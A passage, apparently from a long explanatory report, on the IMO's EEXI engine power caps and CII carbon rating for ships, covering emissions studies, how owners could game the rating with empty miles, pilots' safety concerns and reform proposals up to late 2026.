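| CO2 per hour at the reference power | 4.34 tonnes | 3.11 tonnes |
| EEXI (g per tonne-mile) | 6.20 | 4.96 |
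| Power needed at 12 knots | 4,720 kW | 4,720 kW |
| CO2 per mile at 12 knots | 0.23 tonnes | 0.23 tonnes |

The last two rows don't change because the ship never needed more than 4,720 kilowatts for its ordinary work. The index improves by 20% because the calculation now uses a speed of 12.5 knots instead of 14, although the ship actually sailed at 12 knots both before and after the cap.

A real owner would need a slightly tighter cap, because the auxiliary engines would still emit as much as before. If they originally emitted 5% as much as the main engine at its reference power, the cap would have to be about 63%.

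### Three studies with very different percentages

In a 2020 study for the ICCT, *Potential CO2 reductions under the Energy Efficiency Existing Ship Index*, Rutherford, Mao and Comer tested the proposed standard against how ships sailed in 2019. They used ship-tracking signals to estimate how much engine power each container ship, oil tanker and bulk carrier used in every hour of cruising. Whenever a ship had exceeded its proposed cap, they reduced its power to the cap and recalculated its speed and fuel use. They then added sailing hours so that the slowed ships covered the same distance.

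The IMO had not yet chosen 83%, so they modelled assessments at 75% and 87% of the cap. All the powers below are percentages of the engine's original maximum:

| Ship type | Average power used in 2019 | Average power allowed, assessed at 75% | Average power allowed, assessed at 87% | Fall in average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container ships | 38% | 76% | 68% | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| Oil tankers | 49% | 74% | 65% | 0.9% to 1.8% |
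| Bulk carriers | 50% | 77% | 67% | 0.6% to 1.3% |

The caps would still have slowed ships a little, because ships sometimes went faster than the caps would allow. Tankers of 20,000 to 60,000 deadweight tonnes, the group that includes the invented tanker above, would have slowed the most, by 2.7% to 4.7%. They could have used only 52% to 60% of their original power, not far above the 49% they averaged.

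If the standard had applied in 2019, it would have cut the three fleets' emissions by 1.4% to 2.9%. Rutherford and colleagues projected a cut of only 0.7% to 1.3% in 2030, because ships built after 2019 would by then burn 55% of the fuel and would comply without capping their engine power.

The emissions savings are not proportional to the cut in engine power. Earlier the same year, *Limiting engine power to reduce CO2 emissions from existing ships* (Rutherford, Mao and colleagues, 2020) found that cutting maximum power by 20% or less would barely reduce emissions. Cuts of 30% to 40% would reduce them by 2% to 6%, and cuts of 50% or more by 8% to 19%.

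NAPA, a Finnish technology company, studied the 2019 voyages of 1,500 bulk carriers and got a larger figure. It estimated that the EEXI would have cut their CO2 emissions by 6.6%, according to *Research*, a news report on the study in The Maritime Executive. The caps would have limited ships only at their peak speeds, and for most of the year ships would have operated much as before. NAPA's lead research engineer compared the caps to lowering the top speed of European cars from 160 to 130 km/h, which would affect only drivers on the German autobahn.

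NAPA's estimate is higher than the ICCT's partly because NAPA did not hold transport work constant. Its ships sailed more slowly and did about 2% less transport work, and its 6.6% reduction includes the emissions this avoided. Per unit of transport capacity, the reduction was 4.6%, which is the fairer comparison with the ICCT's 1.4% to 2.9% for 2019. The ICCT's lower figures for 2030 also allow for new ships, while NAPA estimated only what would have happened in 2019.

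The remaining difference seems to come from how often ships were above their caps in each study. A 2% loss of transport capacity suggests that NAPA's bulk carriers slowed by about 2%, while the ICCT's slowed by 1.3% at most. Fuel per mile varies roughly with the square of speed, so a small difference in speed produces a larger difference in emissions. NAPA described its research as preliminary, and neither study had data on what owners would do once the caps were in place.

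Shipping companies' records also suggest that the power limits affected few hours of sailing. One fleet of large tankers described by Zero Carbon Shipping had spent 0.7% of its time above the power limit when loaded and 2.6% when empty. A fleet of container ships had exceeded the limit for no more than 2% to 4% of its sailing time, usually by less than a knot.

In *Decarbonization of Maritime Transportation*, Kanberoğlu, Turan and Kökkülünk (2023) reported that limiting engine power raised the share of 1,077 Turkish-owned ships that met the standard from 15.6% to 53.1%. They recalculated each ship's index with 10%, 20% and 30% less engine power but did not estimate the ships' emissions at sea. A fleet could therefore go from mostly failing the standard to mostly meeting it while burning the same amount of fuel.

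The figures of 15.6% and 53.1% come from the paper's summary and don't match its detailed results, in which 375 ships (35% of the fleet) passed without a cap, and 444, 543 and 659 (61%) passed with the three successive cuts. Kanberoğlu and colleagues also seem to have assessed capped engines at 75% of the cap instead of the 83% the rule requires. At 83%, a 10% cut would have helped almost no ships pass.

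Even with 30% less power, only 40 of the bulk carriers and one roll-on, roll-off cargo ship passed, so some ships needed deeper cuts or new equipment. But neither version of the results provides much evidence about the climate.

### What the cap is worth when freight rates rise

An engine power cap that has no effect on a ship travelling at 12 knots may still prevent it from returning to 15. After the 2008 recession, there were too many ships for the available cargo, and owners slowed them down to save fuel and absorb the spare capacity. Average speeds fell by about 20% between 2008 and 2015. Tankers of 20,000 to 60,000 deadweight averaged 15.8 knots in 2008 and 11.6 in 2018, according to the earlier paper by Rutherford and colleagues. If freight rates rose enough, owners would have reason to speed up again.

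The invented tanker gives a rough idea of the cap's benefit. Without the cap, it could sail at 15 knots, using 92% of its original power and about 56% more fuel per mile than at 12 knots. With the cap, its top speed is 13.3 knots, at which it uses about 23% more fuel per mile than at 12. In a boom, the cap would therefore cut fuel use per mile by about a fifth compared with sailing at 15 knots, though emissions per mile would still be well above their current level.

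The number of ships with caps this tight depends on how the IMO assesses them. Rutherford and colleagues concluded that cutting maximum power by about 30% would begin to protect against a rebound in speed. Assessing ships at 75% of their capped power would have required average cuts of 23% to 26%, and assessing them at 87% would have required 32% to 35%. The IMO adopted 83%, which should put the average cut near 30%, about where the protection begins.

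The protection is uneven across the fleet. Zero Carbon Shipping examined 52 container ships and found that the caps would lower top speed by about 15% on the smaller ones but only 4% on the largest. Older ships generally need tighter caps, which makes them less useful when customers want speed and may lead owners to scrap them sooner. *Engine Power Limiters* (2024), a position paper by marine pilots, considers this the main effect of the EEXI, more than any reduction in emissions from ships at sea.

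Under 2019 market conditions, capping engine power counts as gaming for most ships, because it improves the index a lot and barely changes emissions. The case is unusual because the IMO expected owners to do this and wrote the instructions. In a boom, when ships would otherwise sail faster, the same cap would reduce emissions. The ICCT therefore objects less to the cap than to counting the improvement in the index as a cut in emissions.

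### The precedent of the EEDI

Designers of new ships had already learned that lowering engine power improves a ship's score. Since 2013, the EEDI has required most new ships to score at or below the reference line, and later phases lowered the limit by 10%, 20% and 30%. The standard took effect when fuel was expensive and ships were slowing down, so buyers wanted less powerful engines anyway. Nearly every ship built since then has had a derated engine, one adjusted to deliver less power than it could. Companies that contributed to the Zero Carbon Shipping report said that derating alone could be enough to comply.

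Container ships passed by a wide margin. Those built from 2015 to 2019 generally had to score only 10% below the reference line, but the ICCT found that on average they already scored 1% better than their EEXI limits, which for most sizes are 20% to 50% below the line. Tankers of the same age scored 23% worse than their EEXI limits.

However, reducing power can save much more fuel on a new ship than on an old one, because the designer can match the engine to the ship's sailing speed and fit a larger, slower-turning propeller. Limiting an old engine with a stop screw does neither. In a fleet of 27 large tankers described by Zero Carbon Shipping, the eight that met the EEDI's second phase had better CII ratings than the older ones, even though their operator ran them all in much the same way. Some of that improvement might have happened without the standard, since high fuel prices also gave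 shipyards a reason to design efficient ships.

The EEDI can also give a ship credit for fuel it doesn't burn. If a ship can run on either oil or liquefied natural gas, the calculation may treat gas as its main fuel, which lowers the score by about 20%, even though the owner can still buy oil. When the ship does burn gas, the index counts only carbon dioxide and leaves out any escaped methane, another greenhouse gas.

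Rewarding low power risked encouraging designers to fit engines too weak to keep a ship under control in a storm. The IMO responded with rules on minimum propulsion power for new ships, including interim guidelines in 2013. A cap on an existing ship's engine could take its power below that minimum, but Rutherford and colleagues did not expect this to make ships less safe, because the captain could override the cap.

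### Pilots and the time it takes to lift a cap

A ship entering a harbour usually takes on a pilot, a local expert who directs it through the channel. Pilots normally use much less power than the cap allows, but occasionally they need a lot of power immediately. A burst of power pushes water past the rudder and helps a large ship turn, and full power astern helps it stop. In a narrow channel, the crew may not have several minutes to unlock the engine.

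In December 2023, associations of shipowners, pilots and harbour masters told the IMO that power limits were raising the risk of near misses. ICS, IMPA and IHMA's *Addressing the emerging risks associated with the use of shaft or engine* (2023) reports that crews needed 5 to 20 minutes to lift some mechanical limits, and that some ships with software limits did not have the password on board. Crews were sometimes reluctant to use the override or unsure who had the authority to use it, and some never told the pilot that the ship had a cap. Some owners had also limited power by more than the EEXI required.

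The submission gives no count of the near misses, so it is better evidence of how the trouble arises than of how often. By contrast, Maritime Cyprus' *Updating the manoeuvring characteristics for shaft/power limitation systems* (2025) calls the effect on manoeuvring only marginal. Both could be right, since a cap can make no difference on ordinary arrivals and still matter in an emergency. *Engine Power Limiters*, written by pilots, calls for full power to be available throughout pilotage waters and warns that ports may require extra tugs for a ship that handles badly, or even turn it away.

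The IMO's *Amendments to the 2021 Guidelines on the shaft / engine power limitation* (March 2024) allow a captain to lift the cap before entering a hazardous area, provided the crew logs it and resets the cap as soon as possible. The card the captain gives the pilot should describe how the ship handles with and without the cap. However, the amendments set no limit on how long the cap can stay lifted.

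They also accept systems that do not physically limit power. In these systems, which some governments had already approved, an alarm sounds on the bridge when the ship exceeds its limit, and the crew must then reduce power by hand. The pilots' and shipowners' associations favoured this arrangement because the reserve power is available instantly. The alarm may be delayed by up to five minutes if the ship exceeds the limit briefly and accidentally, for instance in heavy seas. The "cap" on these ships is an instruction to the crew, and an inspector has to rely on the ship's records to check whether they followed it.

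## What ships have done since the ratings took effect in 2023

In 2023 and 2024, the first two years of grades, most kinds of ship slowed down, which reduces emissions per mile as well as improving the score. The CII formula also gives owners a reason to sail extra miles. The fleet's figures contain no clear sign of widespread empty sailing, but gaming by a small part of the fleet would not show up in them.

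### What gaming would look like

By October, an owner has nine months of fuel records and can work out how many empty miles would move a ship into a better grade before the year ends. If owners act on this, ships near a grade boundary should sail more empty miles late in the year than ships well inside a grade, and more than similar ships sailed before 2023. Scores should also bunch just inside grades C and D, because three Ds in a row or a single E leads to a corrective plan. Some ships might also take longer routes than fuel costs and freight rates can explain.

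Each of these patterns could have an innocent cause. Some cargoes are seasonal, and captains take longer routes to avoid storms. Owners who slow their ships just enough to earn a C would also cause bunching, but they would be cutting emissions. The most convincing evidence of gaming would be ships that were close to a boundary in autumn and then sailed slowly and empty, away from any likely cargo.

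Few outsiders can look for this because, as CE Delft's *Ship Fuel Consumption Data* (2025) explains, the public has no free access to the IMO's fuel records and grades for individual ships. Some companies sell their own figures, but these are likely to be estimates. Shi, Moutzouris and Copeland write in their policy briefing *IMO Short-term Measures* (2026) that the present formula encourages detours. They cite the proof by Wang and colleagues and one other paper, but give no voyage data.

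Ds lead to a corrective plan only after three in a row, which no ship could have until the end of 2025. In 2023 and 2024, only an E led directly to a plan.

### Grades in the first two years

ICS (2026) reproduces the IMO's figures for the world fleet. The last two columns leave out ships with no reported grade:

| Grade | All ships, 2023 | All ships, 2024 | Graded ships, 2023 | Graded ships, 2024 |
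|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19.3% | 19.7% | 22.4% | 21.6% |
| B | 21.1% | 21.4% | 24.5% | 23.5% |
| C | 26.6% | 29.4% | 30.9% | 32.2% |
| D | 13.7% | 15.2% | 15.9% | 16.7% |
| E | 5.4% | 5.5% | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| Not reported | 13.9% | 8.9% | | |

The share of graded ships with a C or better fell from 77.8% to 77.3%, according to *IMO DCS 2024*, an analysis by the shipping consultancy Drewry. The required values fell by about 2% between the two years, so the fleet had to improve slightly just to keep its grades.

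The share of ships rated C grew while the shares rated A and B shrank. Ships bunching just inside the limit for grade C could have contributed, but so could A and B ships dropping a grade as the limits tightened. For tankers, grade C runs from 93% to 108% of the required value, so a cluster of ships at 107% would not show up in these figures.

Shi and colleagues, using data from the shipbroker Clarksons, report an estimate that about 36% of the bulk carrier, tanker and container fleet will get a D or an E in 2026. In 2024, 23% of all graded ships did. Most of the difference could come from the required values alone, which fall by another 4.3% between 2024 and 2026. If every ship had the tanker boundaries and the C-rated ships were spread evenly across their band, about a third of them would drop to a D without any change in their scores, raising the share of Ds and Es to about 33%. The estimate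 is therefore roughly consistent with ships barely improving. It also means that more owners will have a grade they want to change.

### Comparing miles sailed with cargo carried

If many owners added empty miles, the fleet's AER, which counts capacity, would improve more than its EEOI, which counts cargo. The IMO's *Report on annual carbon intensity and efficiency of the fleet* (2025) gives both, in grams of CO2 per tonne-mile:

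| Year | AER | Estimated EEOI | Fuel (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5.90 | 10.94 | 213 |
| 2022 | 5.66 | 10.89 | 213 |
| 2023 | 5.32 | 10.42 | 211 |
| 2024 | 5.29 | 10.08 | 223 |

From 2022 to 2024, the AER fell by 6.5% and the EEOI by 7.4%. Widespread empty sailing would have made the AER fall more than the EEOI. That did happen between 2019 and 2022, when the AER fell by 4.1% and the EEOI by 0.5%, but the ratings were not yet in force.

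Comparing the fleet's AER with its EEOI can't detect gaming on a small scale. In the earlier example, a tanker lowered its AER by 4.4% by sailing 5,000 extra miles empty, and its EEOI would have risen by 7.5% because it carried no more cargo. If one ship in twenty did the same, the fleet's AER would fall by about 0.2% and its EEOI would rise by about 0.4%. The actual changes in the two measures differ by much more than that. In 2023 the AER improved by 1.7 percentage points more than the EEOI, and in 2024 the EEOI improved by 2.7 points more than the AER.

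The EEOI is also an estimate. The consultancy UMAS International calculated it from ship-tracking signals, which include how deep each ship sits in the water. Crews enter this depth inconsistently, and a ship can sit low because it is carrying ballast water instead of cargo. The comparison can't reveal detours with cargo on board either, because these improve both measures.

Oil tankers come closest to the pattern gaming would produce. For the largest, those of at least 200,000 deadweight tonnes, the median AER was 9.8% lower in 2024 than in 2019, but the median EEOI was 3.6% higher. AER fell and EEOI rose in four of the seven tanker size classes with data. However, the comparison starts four years before the first grades, and the oil trade changed greatly after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, which could have left more tankers returning empty. The largest bulk carriers have a similar incentive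 to game the rating, yet their EEOI fell by 10.6%, more than their AER. The tanker figures are therefore weak evidence of gaming, though they are a good reason to examine individual voyages.

### Slower bulk carriers

The maritime data company Veson Nautical found that bulk carriers' emissions had fallen by 5 million tonnes, or 2.5%, since the start of 2021, even though the ships were travelling further. According to IBJ's *Veson* (2024), a trade-press report on the research, the company attributed this mainly to ships slowing down to comply with the CII and EEXI. The average speed of Panamaxes, a class of large bulk carrier, fell 3.3%, from 11.66 knots in 2018 to 11.27 in 2024, which should save about 6.5% of the main engine's fuel per mile.

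Panamax charter rates peaked 23% higher in 2024 than in 2018, and owners usually speed up when they can charge more. Ships slowed down instead, which supports Veson's explanation, but both of its comparisons start before the rules took effect. Some owners may have started preparing when the IMO settled the rules in June 2021, but that cannot explain a slowdown before then. Higher fuel prices also encourage owners to slow down, and newer ships burn less fuel at any speed.

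Comparing older ships with newer ones is more informative, because the rules constrain older ships more. World Cargo News reported a comparison by the shipbroker Intermodal of Supramaxes, which are mid-sized bulk carriers. Earnings improved in the second half of 2023, yet the older designs slowed down and stayed below 11 knots, while the modern, fuel-efficient ships averaged 11.15 knots. Higher earnings give owners a reason to sail faster, so something probably held the older ships back, plausibly the power caps and ratings.

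Most of the slowdown was common to both groups, though. Modern ships were sailing 7.8% slower than their highest speed of the previous five years, and older ships 7.3% slower. Speeds had peaked in mid-2021, so any comparison that starts there shows a large drop. Older ships also burn more fuel per mile, which gives their owners more reason to slow down when fuel is expensive. The rules probably slowed older bulk carriers somewhat, but the published figures don't show by how much.

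Ships that sail to Europe, by contrast, showed no lasting slowdown between 2018 and 2024, according to the European Commission (2026), which collects fuel and distance records for voyages to, from and between European ports. Ten of its 15 ship types were faster in 2024 than in 2018, and oil tankers were 13% faster. But 11 of the 15 slowed down between 2023 and 2024, and Drewry reports that the average speed of the world fleet has dropped since the rules took effect.

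The Council of the EU (2024) warned in a draft submission to the IMO that the CII's own effect on carbon intensity would be hard to establish. Companies' own reports offer some evidence of improvement at sea. MarineLink's *Charterers and Shipowners Stabilize Climate Alignment Scores* (2026) covers a voluntary scheme whose members represent about 14% of seaborne trade. Of the 29 members that reported in both 2024 and 2025, 20 reduced their emissions intensity, and many credited better choices of speed and route. But companies that volunteer to publish their emissions are unlikely to be typical.

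A ship that slows down to get a better grade burns less fuel for each mile it carries its cargo, so slowing down is not gaming. If the rules caused part of the slowdown, they did some of what the IMO intended.

### A natural experiment in the Red Sea

From late 2023, attacks on ships in the Red Sea led many companies to avoid the Suez Canal and sail around Africa. By June 2024, about half as many ships were using the canal as in spring and summer 2023. The companies chose the longer route for safety, not to improve their grades, so the diversions test how the formula treats extra distance.

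Container ships changed the most. On voyages covered by the European Commission's data, their total distance rose by 29% in 2024, their average speed by 2.2% and their emissions by 46%. The number of containers handled in the main EU ports rose by only 4.4%. Under the CII, longer voyages should have improved the ships' scores and higher speeds should have worsened them.

By a rough calculation, the effects of longer distance and higher speed nearly cancelled out. Container ships sailed farther while their emissions at berth fell by 2.6%, so their berth emissions per mile fell by about a quarter. Shi and colleagues estimate that ships emit 10% to 20% of their CO2 in or near port. If the share was 15% for these ships, the longer distance would have lowered their scores by 3.7%, and going 2.2% faster would have raised them by 3.8%.

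That would have left scores about the same while the limits tightened by 2%, which fits the drop in grades. Drewry reports that the share of container ships with a C or better fell by 5% in 2024, and attributes the fall to higher speed, greater deadweight and more hours under way. Speed is the most convincing of these causes, because extra hours under way add distance as well as fuel use.

Emissions per mile across the container fleet rose by about 13%, more than speed alone can explain. Larger ships probably account for much of the rest. Emissions rose by 58% on voyages into Europe and by 70% on voyages out, but by only 1.3% on voyages within Europe, so the big ships that sail between Asia and Europe accounted for a larger share of the sailing. The CII partly adjusts for ship size by dividing by capacity.

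The diversions also show how much extra CO2 a distance-based measure can miss. Across all ship types, emissions on the monitored voyages rose by 12.9% while the weight of goods handled in EU ports fell by 0.2%, so emissions per tonne of goods rose by about 13%. But the ships also sailed 9.3% further, so their emissions per mile rose by only about 3%. The EEOI has the same weakness when a diverted ship is loaded. This weakness is a case of misfit, because nobody made these diversions to improve a rating.

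### What a better score is worth to a seller

An owner might pay for extra miles if a better score raised the ship's resale value. Lu and Theocharis (2025), in *The influence of energy efficiency and carbon indicators on ship prices*, studied 1,474 sales of tankers and small bulk carriers between January 2020 and July 2023. They first compared the average prices of ships by grade:

| Ship type | Grades A to C | Grades D and E |
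|---|---|---|
| Aframax tankers (about 110,000 deadweight) | $29 million | $21 million |
| Handymax tankers (about 46,000) | $18 million | $12 million |
| Handysize bulk carriers (about 33,000) | $15 million | $12 million |

Much of this difference reflects age, since the A-rated Aframaxes were 6 years old on average and the D-rated ones 19. Lu and Theocharis therefore also estimated the AER's effect on price among ships of the same age and size and at the same charter rates. A 1% higher AER went with a price 0.30% lower for the bulk carriers, 0.14% to 0.19% lower for the Aframaxes and 0.07% lower for the Handymaxes. The EEXI had a larger effect for both kinds of tanker, with a 1% higher EEXI going with a price 0.40% to 0.46% lower for the Aframaxes and 0.25% lower for the Handymaxes. It had no clear effect on the price of the bulk carriers.

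A rough calculation from these estimates suggests that gaming would not pay for the 50,000-deadweight tanker in the earlier example. The tanker needed about 1,600 empty miles to move from a C to a B, which improved its AER by 1.5%. For a Handymax tanker at the average price of $17 million, that improvement would be associated with a price about $17,000 higher. Sailing the extra miles would burn about 90 tonnes of fuel, which would cost a little under $80,000 at $854 a tonne, the Singapore price listed beside Ship & Bunker's *Bahamas, Liberia and Industry Bodies Propose Revising IMO CII Reference Lines* (2026). If the ship would otherwise have burned fuel at anchor, the net cost could be less than half that, but it would still exceed the gain.

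The same 1.5% would be worth nearly $60,000 on an average small bulk carrier, so an owner about to sell one might profit, assuming buyers would pay for a score improved by empty miles. Buyers may value a low AER mainly as a sign of low fuel bills. If so, a buyer who checked the ship's voyages would pay nothing extra.

The study also can't show what buyers pay for an official grade, because most of the sales happened before the CII took effect and the IMO's first grades came in 2024. Its price estimates use the score instead of the grade, so they don't show whether prices jump at the boundary between two grades. One Handymax in the data had an AER of 378 grams per tonne-mile, almost 50 times the average, which may have distorted the result for Handymaxes.

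### Weak penalties and costly miles

The rules give owners little reason to spend this money. Shi and colleagues blame the poor grades partly on the lack of clear consequences for ships that miss the standard. Writing the corrective plan for an E rating probably costs less than several days of empty sailing. Since 2024, owners have also had to buy emission allowances for voyages to and from European ports, so extra miles on those voyages now cost them allowances as well as fuel.

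Deliberate detours are plausibly rare, because the penalties for a poor rating are weak and extra miles cost money. Swapping ships between routes avoids the cost of an extra voyage and would barely show in the fleet's average figures. The incentive to game the ratings should grow as the limits tighten, especially for owners whose ships have already been rated D two years in a row.

Many of the published complaints about the CII come from shipowners who would benefit from a looser rule. ICS, which represents them, collected 212 voluntary reports for 2024, mostly from bulk carriers. Of these ships, 35% were rated D or E, compared with 23% of all rated ships worldwide. ICS acknowledges that owners who felt the system had treated them unfairly were probably more likely to respond.

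They complained most often about waiting in port (38 responses) and short voyages (28). Another 22 objected that the rating penalises ships that spend much of their time loaded, which is the same bias that rewards empty sailing. But when ICS asked for improvements, it received 18 proposals to exclude waiting time beyond 15 days, 18 to exclude bad weather, and only one to count the cargo actually carried. Either exclusion would improve the grades of the ships it covered, while counting cargo would worsen some ships' grades.

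Shipowners have an interest in criticizing the formula, but independent researchers agree that it rewards empty sailing. Their argument is about an incentive, though, and neither ICS's survey nor the IMO's fleet averages identify a ship that sailed extra miles to improve its grade.

Since January 2026, owners have also had to report the transport work their ships do and to separate the fuel burned under way from other fuel use. The IMO will receive the first full set of these data in 2027, according to Ship & Bunker. Anyone with access to the records of individual ships could then look for ships whose grades improved while they carried less cargo per mile, and check their voyages against tracking data.

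## Attempts to repair the carbon rating

The IMO built some exceptions into the CII before the first grades came out, and it is now partway through a review that may replace the formula. Meanwhile, the limits keep tightening under the current formula. Each proposed repair addresses a valid complaint, but most would also give owners something new to influence.

### Exceptions already in the rating

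DNV's *Corrected CII* lists allowances for particular ships and situations. Some leave part of a ship's sailing out of the calculation, and others reduce the score directly. The last column of the table is an inference from how the allowances work, not a record of what owners have done:

| Allowance | Who can use it | What an owner could influence |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies and saving life | All ships | How much of a voyage counts as an emergency |
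| Sailing in ice | Ships strengthened for ice | How much fuel the ship burns inside the ice |
| Ship-to-ship transfers | Oil tankers that move cargo between ships at sea | How many voyages qualify |
| Shuttle work | Shuttle tankers with thrusters that hold them in position | Whether a ship has the equipment |
| Electricity for cargo | Ships that carry refrigerated containers, among others | How much electricity counts as cargo cooling |

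Suppose the 50,000-deadweight-tonne tanker from the earlier examples is strengthened for ice. It emits 12,000 tonnes of CO2 over 40,000 miles and scores 6.0 g per tonne-mile, a C in 2026. If it sailed 2,000 of those miles through ice and emitted 1,000 tonnes doing so, excluding both the miles and the emissions lowers the score to 5.79 g, a B. That seems fair, because the owner can't do much about ice.

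But the fuel burned in the ice no longer affects the grade. The captain could hurry through the ice, emitting an extra 100 tonnes, and use the time gained to sail more slowly in open water, saving 60 tonnes. Total emissions would rise by 40 tonnes, yet the score would fall to 5.76 g. Any allowance that leaves fuel out of the rating also removes the rating's incentive to save that fuel.

### Four ways to treat time in port

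Most of the complaints concern fuel burned in port, and Shi and colleagues compare four ways of handling it. The same tanker illustrates all four if 1,800 of its 12,000 tonnes, or 15%, come from time in port.

Leaving the formula alone adds no administrative work, but it still penalizes owners for delays they didn't cause and rewards detours, such as the 5,000 slow, empty miles that gained this ship 4.4%.

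Excluding port emissions would be almost as simple, and a queue outside a harbour would no longer worsen a ship's grade. The change would also weaken the incentive to sail extra miles, because those miles could no longer dilute port emissions. The tanker would average 0.255 tonnes of CO2 per mile instead of 0.30, and another voyage like its usual ones would not change that average. Slow, empty miles at 0.18 tonnes each would still lower it, but the 5,000-mile detour would improve the score by only 3.3%.

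Narrowing the CII to ships under way would remove 10% to 20% of a typical ship's emissions, and almost half of a cruise ship's, from the rating. Owners would have less reason to work with ports and customers to shorten waits. They could also shift fuel use to times when the ship isn't under way. For example, a tanker could get a better score without saving any fuel by cleaning its tanks at anchor instead of on the way. The environmental groups CSC and EDF oppose the change and want the IMO to publish both figures, according to IMO's *Report Of The Marine Environment Protection Committee On Its Eighty Fourth Session*.

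Adjusting for port time would keep those emissions in the rating but compensate ships for delays. One proposal, from Brazil, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, would convert emissions in port into an equivalent sailing distance. The result would depend heavily on the conversion rate. D'Amico's tanker emits about 18 tonnes of CO2 a day in port, so for a ship that averages 0.30 tonnes per mile, a credit of 60 miles a day would leave the score unchanged. With a credit of 100 miles, each day of waiting would improve the score as if the ship had sailed 100 miles slowly and empty.

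The IMO would also have to define what counts as waiting, because a ship stuck in a queue and a ship whose owner is holding out for a higher freight rate can lie at the same anchorage. Shi and colleagues warn that inaccurate corrections could still encourage detours.

Shi and colleagues recommend separate scores at sea and in port. A ship could then no longer hide a poor record in port by sailing extra miles, and its owner could see where the problem was. The score at sea would still reward slow, empty miles, just as it would if the IMO excluded port emissions. The port score would need its own denominator, which owners could also influence. If it measured emissions per hour, a ship could improve it by lingering at anchor with little equipment running. Separate scores would also mean more paperwork, especially for ships on short routes that call at many ports. Shi and colleagues expect that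 the port score would also need its own corrections for weather and other conditions.

### Counting cargo, or cargo and ballast water

None of these four options deals with the fact that the rating uses a ship's capacity instead of its actual cargo. Sharma (2026) points out in *CII Ratings* that this lets two ships share a rating even though one emits far more per tonne delivered. Shi and colleagues suggest counting actual cargo in the longer run, whichever option the IMO chooses for ports.

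The IMO would compare a crude oil tanker with other tankers, most of which also return empty, so this change would penalise a ship only if it sailed empty more than is normal for its type. The objection that it would penalise unavoidable ballast voyages therefore holds only for owners who can't help exceeding that norm, such as those who supply a remote island that exports little.

Shi and colleagues mention a compromise that counts the cargo plus the ballast water an empty ship takes on to stay stable. A ship would then get some credit for its return trip. But the crew controls how much water it pumps in.

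If the tanker carried 40,000 tonnes of cargo on half of its 40,000 miles and 15,000 tonnes of ballast on the other half, its score would be 10.9 g per tonne-mile. With 20,000 tonnes of ballast, the score would improve by 8% to 10.0 g, even though the ship would deliver no more cargo and would burn slightly more fuel to carry the water. The larger amount would also reward empty sailing again. Adding 5,000 slow, empty miles would make the score slightly worse with 15,000 tonnes of ballast, but would improve it with more than about 17,000 tonnes. Counting only cargo avoids this problem but is somewhat unfair to ships on one-way trades.

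### The review, from 2023 to 2028

The IMO began reviewing its efficiency measures in July 2023. Shipowners used the review to argue their case, and ICS submitted d'Amico's study in 2024. The first phase of the review ended in April 2025, according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC 83), 7 to 11 April 2025* (2025).

At that session, members agreed to the faster tightening, which reaches a 21.5% cut in 2030, but left the formula for later. DNV's *IMO MEPC 84* reports that the second phase began in spring 2026 and should finish in 2028. Owners therefore face at least two years of faster tightening under a formula that the IMO may replace.

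Ships now report the cargo they carry, and the spring 2026 session amended the CII guidelines mainly to stop those figures from accidentally changing the grades. IMO's *Amendments to the 2022 Guidelines on Operational Carbon Intensity Indicators* (2026) keep capacity multiplied by total distance in the calculation and allow the cargo data only "for analytical purposes" during the review. Brazil and the other sponsors argued that this would avoid unfair effects on some types of ship.

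Another change, from 2027, requires owners to average the emission factors of the fuels in a biofuel blend by mass instead of energy. Mass is the right basis because the formula applies the factor to tonnes of fuel. Biofuel holds less energy per tonne, so weighting by energy gave it too little influence. For a blend with 30% biofuel, the correction might improve the score by about 2%.

Several other proposals failed or stalled, including an allowance for bad weather. The Cook Islands and other sponsors cited a case study of a cargo ship whose score could vary by up to 45% with the seasons. According to the IMO, opponents argued that such an allowance would discourage better ship design and routes that avoid storms. The Cook Islands replied that ships serving remote islands often have no other route. Both arguments have some force, and an allowance based on normal weather for the route and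 season might satisfy both sides, since a captain couldn't increase it by sailing into a storm.

Members also couldn't agree on a new measure for cruise ships that would divide emissions by size and hours instead of size and miles. Cruise ships spend much of their time in port because passengers want to go ashore, so miles are a poor measure of what they provide. A measure based on hours could also be harder to game. If it counted every hour of the year, a detour would add emissions without enlarging the denominator, which would worsen the score. But a ship laid up for the winter would score very well. The cruise industry supported the measure and said it was disappointed by the delay.

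Better enforcement had broad support and might matter more than the formula, because a poor grade now has few consequences. One proposal would require annual audits of companies with ships rated D or E, starting by 2029. But stricter enforcement would also give companies more reason to seek a better grade, including by sailing without cargo.

In November 2026, the Bahamas, Liberia and several industry groups proposed basing the CII on fuel burned while sailing and recalculating the reference lines with 2026 data. Ship & Bunker reports that they also want the IMO to review the port corrections, some of which would be redundant if port fuel no longer counted. They asked for a study of how grades would change before the IMO adopts new lines.

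The session that ended on 4 December 2026 does not appear to have changed the CII. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports no such decision. The IMO did release new figures that put the fleet's 2025 carbon intensity, again based on capacity instead of cargo, at 33.1% below its 2008 level.

### A charge on emissions and a standard for fuel

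A charge on total emissions would remove the reward for empty miles, because extra sailing could never reduce it. At a hypothetical price of $100 per tonne of CO2, the tanker's 5,000-mile detour, which emits 900 tonnes, would add $90,000 to its bill. The regulator wouldn't need to know whether the ship was loaded, waiting or caught in bad weather. Owners could still commit fraud, since they would save money on every tonne of fuel they left off the records. Pacific and other island states originally asked the IMO for a flat charge of this kind.

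In April 2025, members approved a compromise called the Net-Zero Framework. Its central rule is a fuel standard that limits greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy used, counting emissions from producing the fuel as well as from using it on board. This is another intensity measure, and Lloyd's Register's *MEPC 83 summary report* notes that the basic design was inspired by the CII.

The standard had two limits, one stricter than the other. A ship that missed them would have to buy "remedial units", which would cost $380 per tonne of CO2 for missing the looser limit, according to Ship & Bunker's *Net-Zero Framework Faces Risk of Being Watered Down* (2026). It could instead cover part of its shortfall with surplus units, according to Riviera's *IMO adopts net zero rules industry divided*. The money from remedial units would go into a fund that rewards ships for using very clean fuels.

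Sailing further on the same type of fuel raises a ship's energy use and emissions in the same proportion, so its fuel intensity stays the same. The detour that improves a CII grade would therefore not help a ship meet a limit on fuel intensity. It would add to the owner's costs, but by much less than under a flat charge. If the limit were 10% below the tanker's intensity, the owner would pay for only 90 of the 900 extra tonnes, or $9,000 at $100 per tonne.

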